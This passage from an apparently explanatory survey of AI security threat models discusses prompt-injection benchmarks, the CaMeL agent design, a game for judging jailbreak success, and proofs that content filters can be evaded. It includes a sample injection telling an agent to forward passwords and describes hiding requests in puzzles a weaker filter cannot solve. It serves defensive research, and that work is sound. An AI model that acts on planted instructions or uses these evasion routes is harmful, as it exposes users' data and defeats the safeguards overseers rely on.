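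The definitions are more useful than these first results. All the defenses are tested on the same tasks with the same check, so their scores are comparable. The rules also allow someone to add an automated search for better planted text.

Alpay and Alpay also separate two reasons for a low score. A model may see the attacker's instruction and happen to ignore it, or the instruction may never reach the model. They prove a simple bound for the second kind of protection when a program also inspects each action before the agent carries it out:

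risk ≤ r × (q + (1 − q) × δ)

where q is the chance that the forbidden text gets through to the model, δ is the chance that the model invents the forbidden action by itself, and r is the chance that the inspection misses it. If these are 10%, 1% and 2%, the risk is at most about 0.2%. But they are averages over a given set of attacks. An attacker who finds one text that the inspection always misses can use it every time, which makes r equal to 1 for that attacker.

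### Systems that hold whatever the model does

CaMeL, a design for AI agents, is meant to avoid depending on such probabilities. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, proposed it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

The design assumes that an attacker can make a language model do anything once it reads the attacker's text, so it uses two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps to take. The second reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but it can't use tools and can only return information for the program to use. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks a security policy before every action.

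Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in last week's meeting notes, and an attacker has added an instruction to the notes to forward the user's passwords. The program has no step that accesses passwords, and the model that reads the notes can't add one. The attacker can still replace the address. The software records that the address came from the notes, so a policy can require that the recipient already have permission to read the report, or that the agent ask the user before sending it.

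This resembles a certified defense. Its guarantee covers every text the attacker could write, without a norm or other limit on the text. The guarantee depends on the policies instead of ε, and someone has to write those policies correctly for each tool. It covers only actions and the flow of data, so an attacker can still make the agent summarize a document falsely.

The design also makes agents less useful. With its guarantee in place, it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test set for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It is poorly suited to tasks whose steps depend on what the untrusted text says, such as "do what this email asks". Researchers can compare designs of this kind by how many tasks they complete, but they have to read the policies to compare the guarantees.

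### Judging whether an answer helps

When the attacker wants information, there is no action to check, so the measured success rate can depend heavily on which model judges the answers. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) ran one attack that adjusts a string of added tokens and had three language models judge the answers with the same instructions. The reported success rate was 6% with one judge and 88% with another.

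Their alternative is a game that breaks the judgment into smaller steps. A language model is first given only the answer and writes down the request that the answer would satisfy, leaving out anything the answer merely repeats or refuses. If nothing is left, the jailbreak has failed. Otherwise a model writes five decoys, requests similar to the original but for something different. It then compares the reconstructed request with each decoy and picks whichever of the two is for the same thing as the original, or neither. The jailbreak counts as successful if the reconstruction is picked in at least three of the five comparisons.

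In one example, someone asks how to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices without being caught. The answer begins "Certainly" but explains how to investigate a hacked wallet. A direct judge marked this as a successful jailbreak. In the game, a model that sees only the answer should reconstruct a request for help with an investigation, which doesn't match the original request.

With the game, the three judges' figures for the same attack were 36%, 42% and 48%. The gap between the highest and lowest figures fell from 82 points to 12, though it was as wide as 28 points for other attacks that used a judge. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in how well the attack worked, because each judge also guided its own run of the attack.

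The game almost never mistakes a refusal for a success, but it misses many real ones, since some harmful answers reveal too little to reconstruct the request. Davis and colleagues prove how far such errors can distort the result. Let r be the share of answers from which the request can be recovered, α the largest share of successful jailbreaks that hide the request, and β the largest share of failed ones that reveal it. The true success rate then lies between

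(r − β) / (1 − β) and r / (1 − α)

On sets of human-labeled answers, α averaged about 0.4 and β was at most 0.06. If r is 42%, these values put the true rate between 38% and 70%. The game therefore provides much better evidence that an attack has worked than that a model is safe, and Davis and colleagues say it should not be the sole basis for calling a model safe.

The game also tests whether a response reveals what the user asked for, which is narrower than whether it provides real help. Detailed instructions for a weapon that would never work still count as a success. Finding out whether the instructions would work takes an expert or an experiment.

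### What filters cannot do

Two theoretical results suggest that no exact rule for harmful content could be enforced perfectly. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued that whether a text has a forbidden meaning is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can always get it right. A language model can write programs or encode its answer, and no algorithm can predict what an arbitrary program will do. This argument assumes programs with no limit on length or running time. It also rules out only filters that never err in either direction, since a cautious filter could block any text it can't interpret. Their second argument doesn't need these assumptions. If an attacker splits a forbidden request into harmless parts, a filter that judges each exchange separately has nothing to block.

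In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) considered filters with less computing power than the model they protect. They proved that for some language models, an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. The attacker hides the request in a puzzle that takes a known amount of computation to solve, which the model has time to do but the filter doesn't.

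The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions about how hard such puzzles are, and it applies only if the model solves the puzzle and acts on the solution. A company could train its model not to do so or, at considerable expense, give the filter as much computing power as the model. The result shows that filters with less computing power can't protect every possible model, but it doesn't show how well they protect a particular one.

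### Which parts of the norm-bounded game remain

In the norm-bounded game, the win condition is fixed, the perturbation budget is stated, and an automated search for the worst case takes little compute. The alternatives share these features to different degrees.

| Definition | What limits the attacker | Who decides the winner | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound | ε | a program | yes |
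| Patch | size of the region | a program | yes |
| Bird or bicycle | the image must be unambiguous | at least three people | possible, but people must confirm each image |
| Cost | money, queries or time | depends on the attacker's goal | possible |
| Perplexity bound | how rare the word pairs are | a lookup for the prompt, a model for the answer | yes |
| List of forbidden questions | the length of the contest | the organizer | mostly people so far |
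| Agent game | one planted text per task | a string search | possible, not yet tried |
| CaMeL | nothing in the text | software that enforces a policy | unnecessary for what the policy covers |

All of these threat models define what counts as a win, at least in outline, and most set a budget. Automated search is the feature most likely to be lost when the attacker is realistic, but it is sometimes still possible. Patch attacks are more realistic than norm-bounded ones and just as easy to search for. Automated search also remained possible under the perplexity bound, where search-based attacks did better than attacks built to write fluent text.

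Searching for attacks becomes slow or unreliable when someone has to interpret the results. An algorithm can try a million patches or planted emails overnight if a program can score them, but three people can't judge a million bird pictures in that time. Replacing the people with a model makes the search fast again, but it may then find inputs that fool that model instead of the defense. Realistic attackers are therefore easiest to define precisely when a computer can recognize the harm, such as a sent email or a failure to detect a marked object, and hardest when the harm depends on what a text means to its reader.
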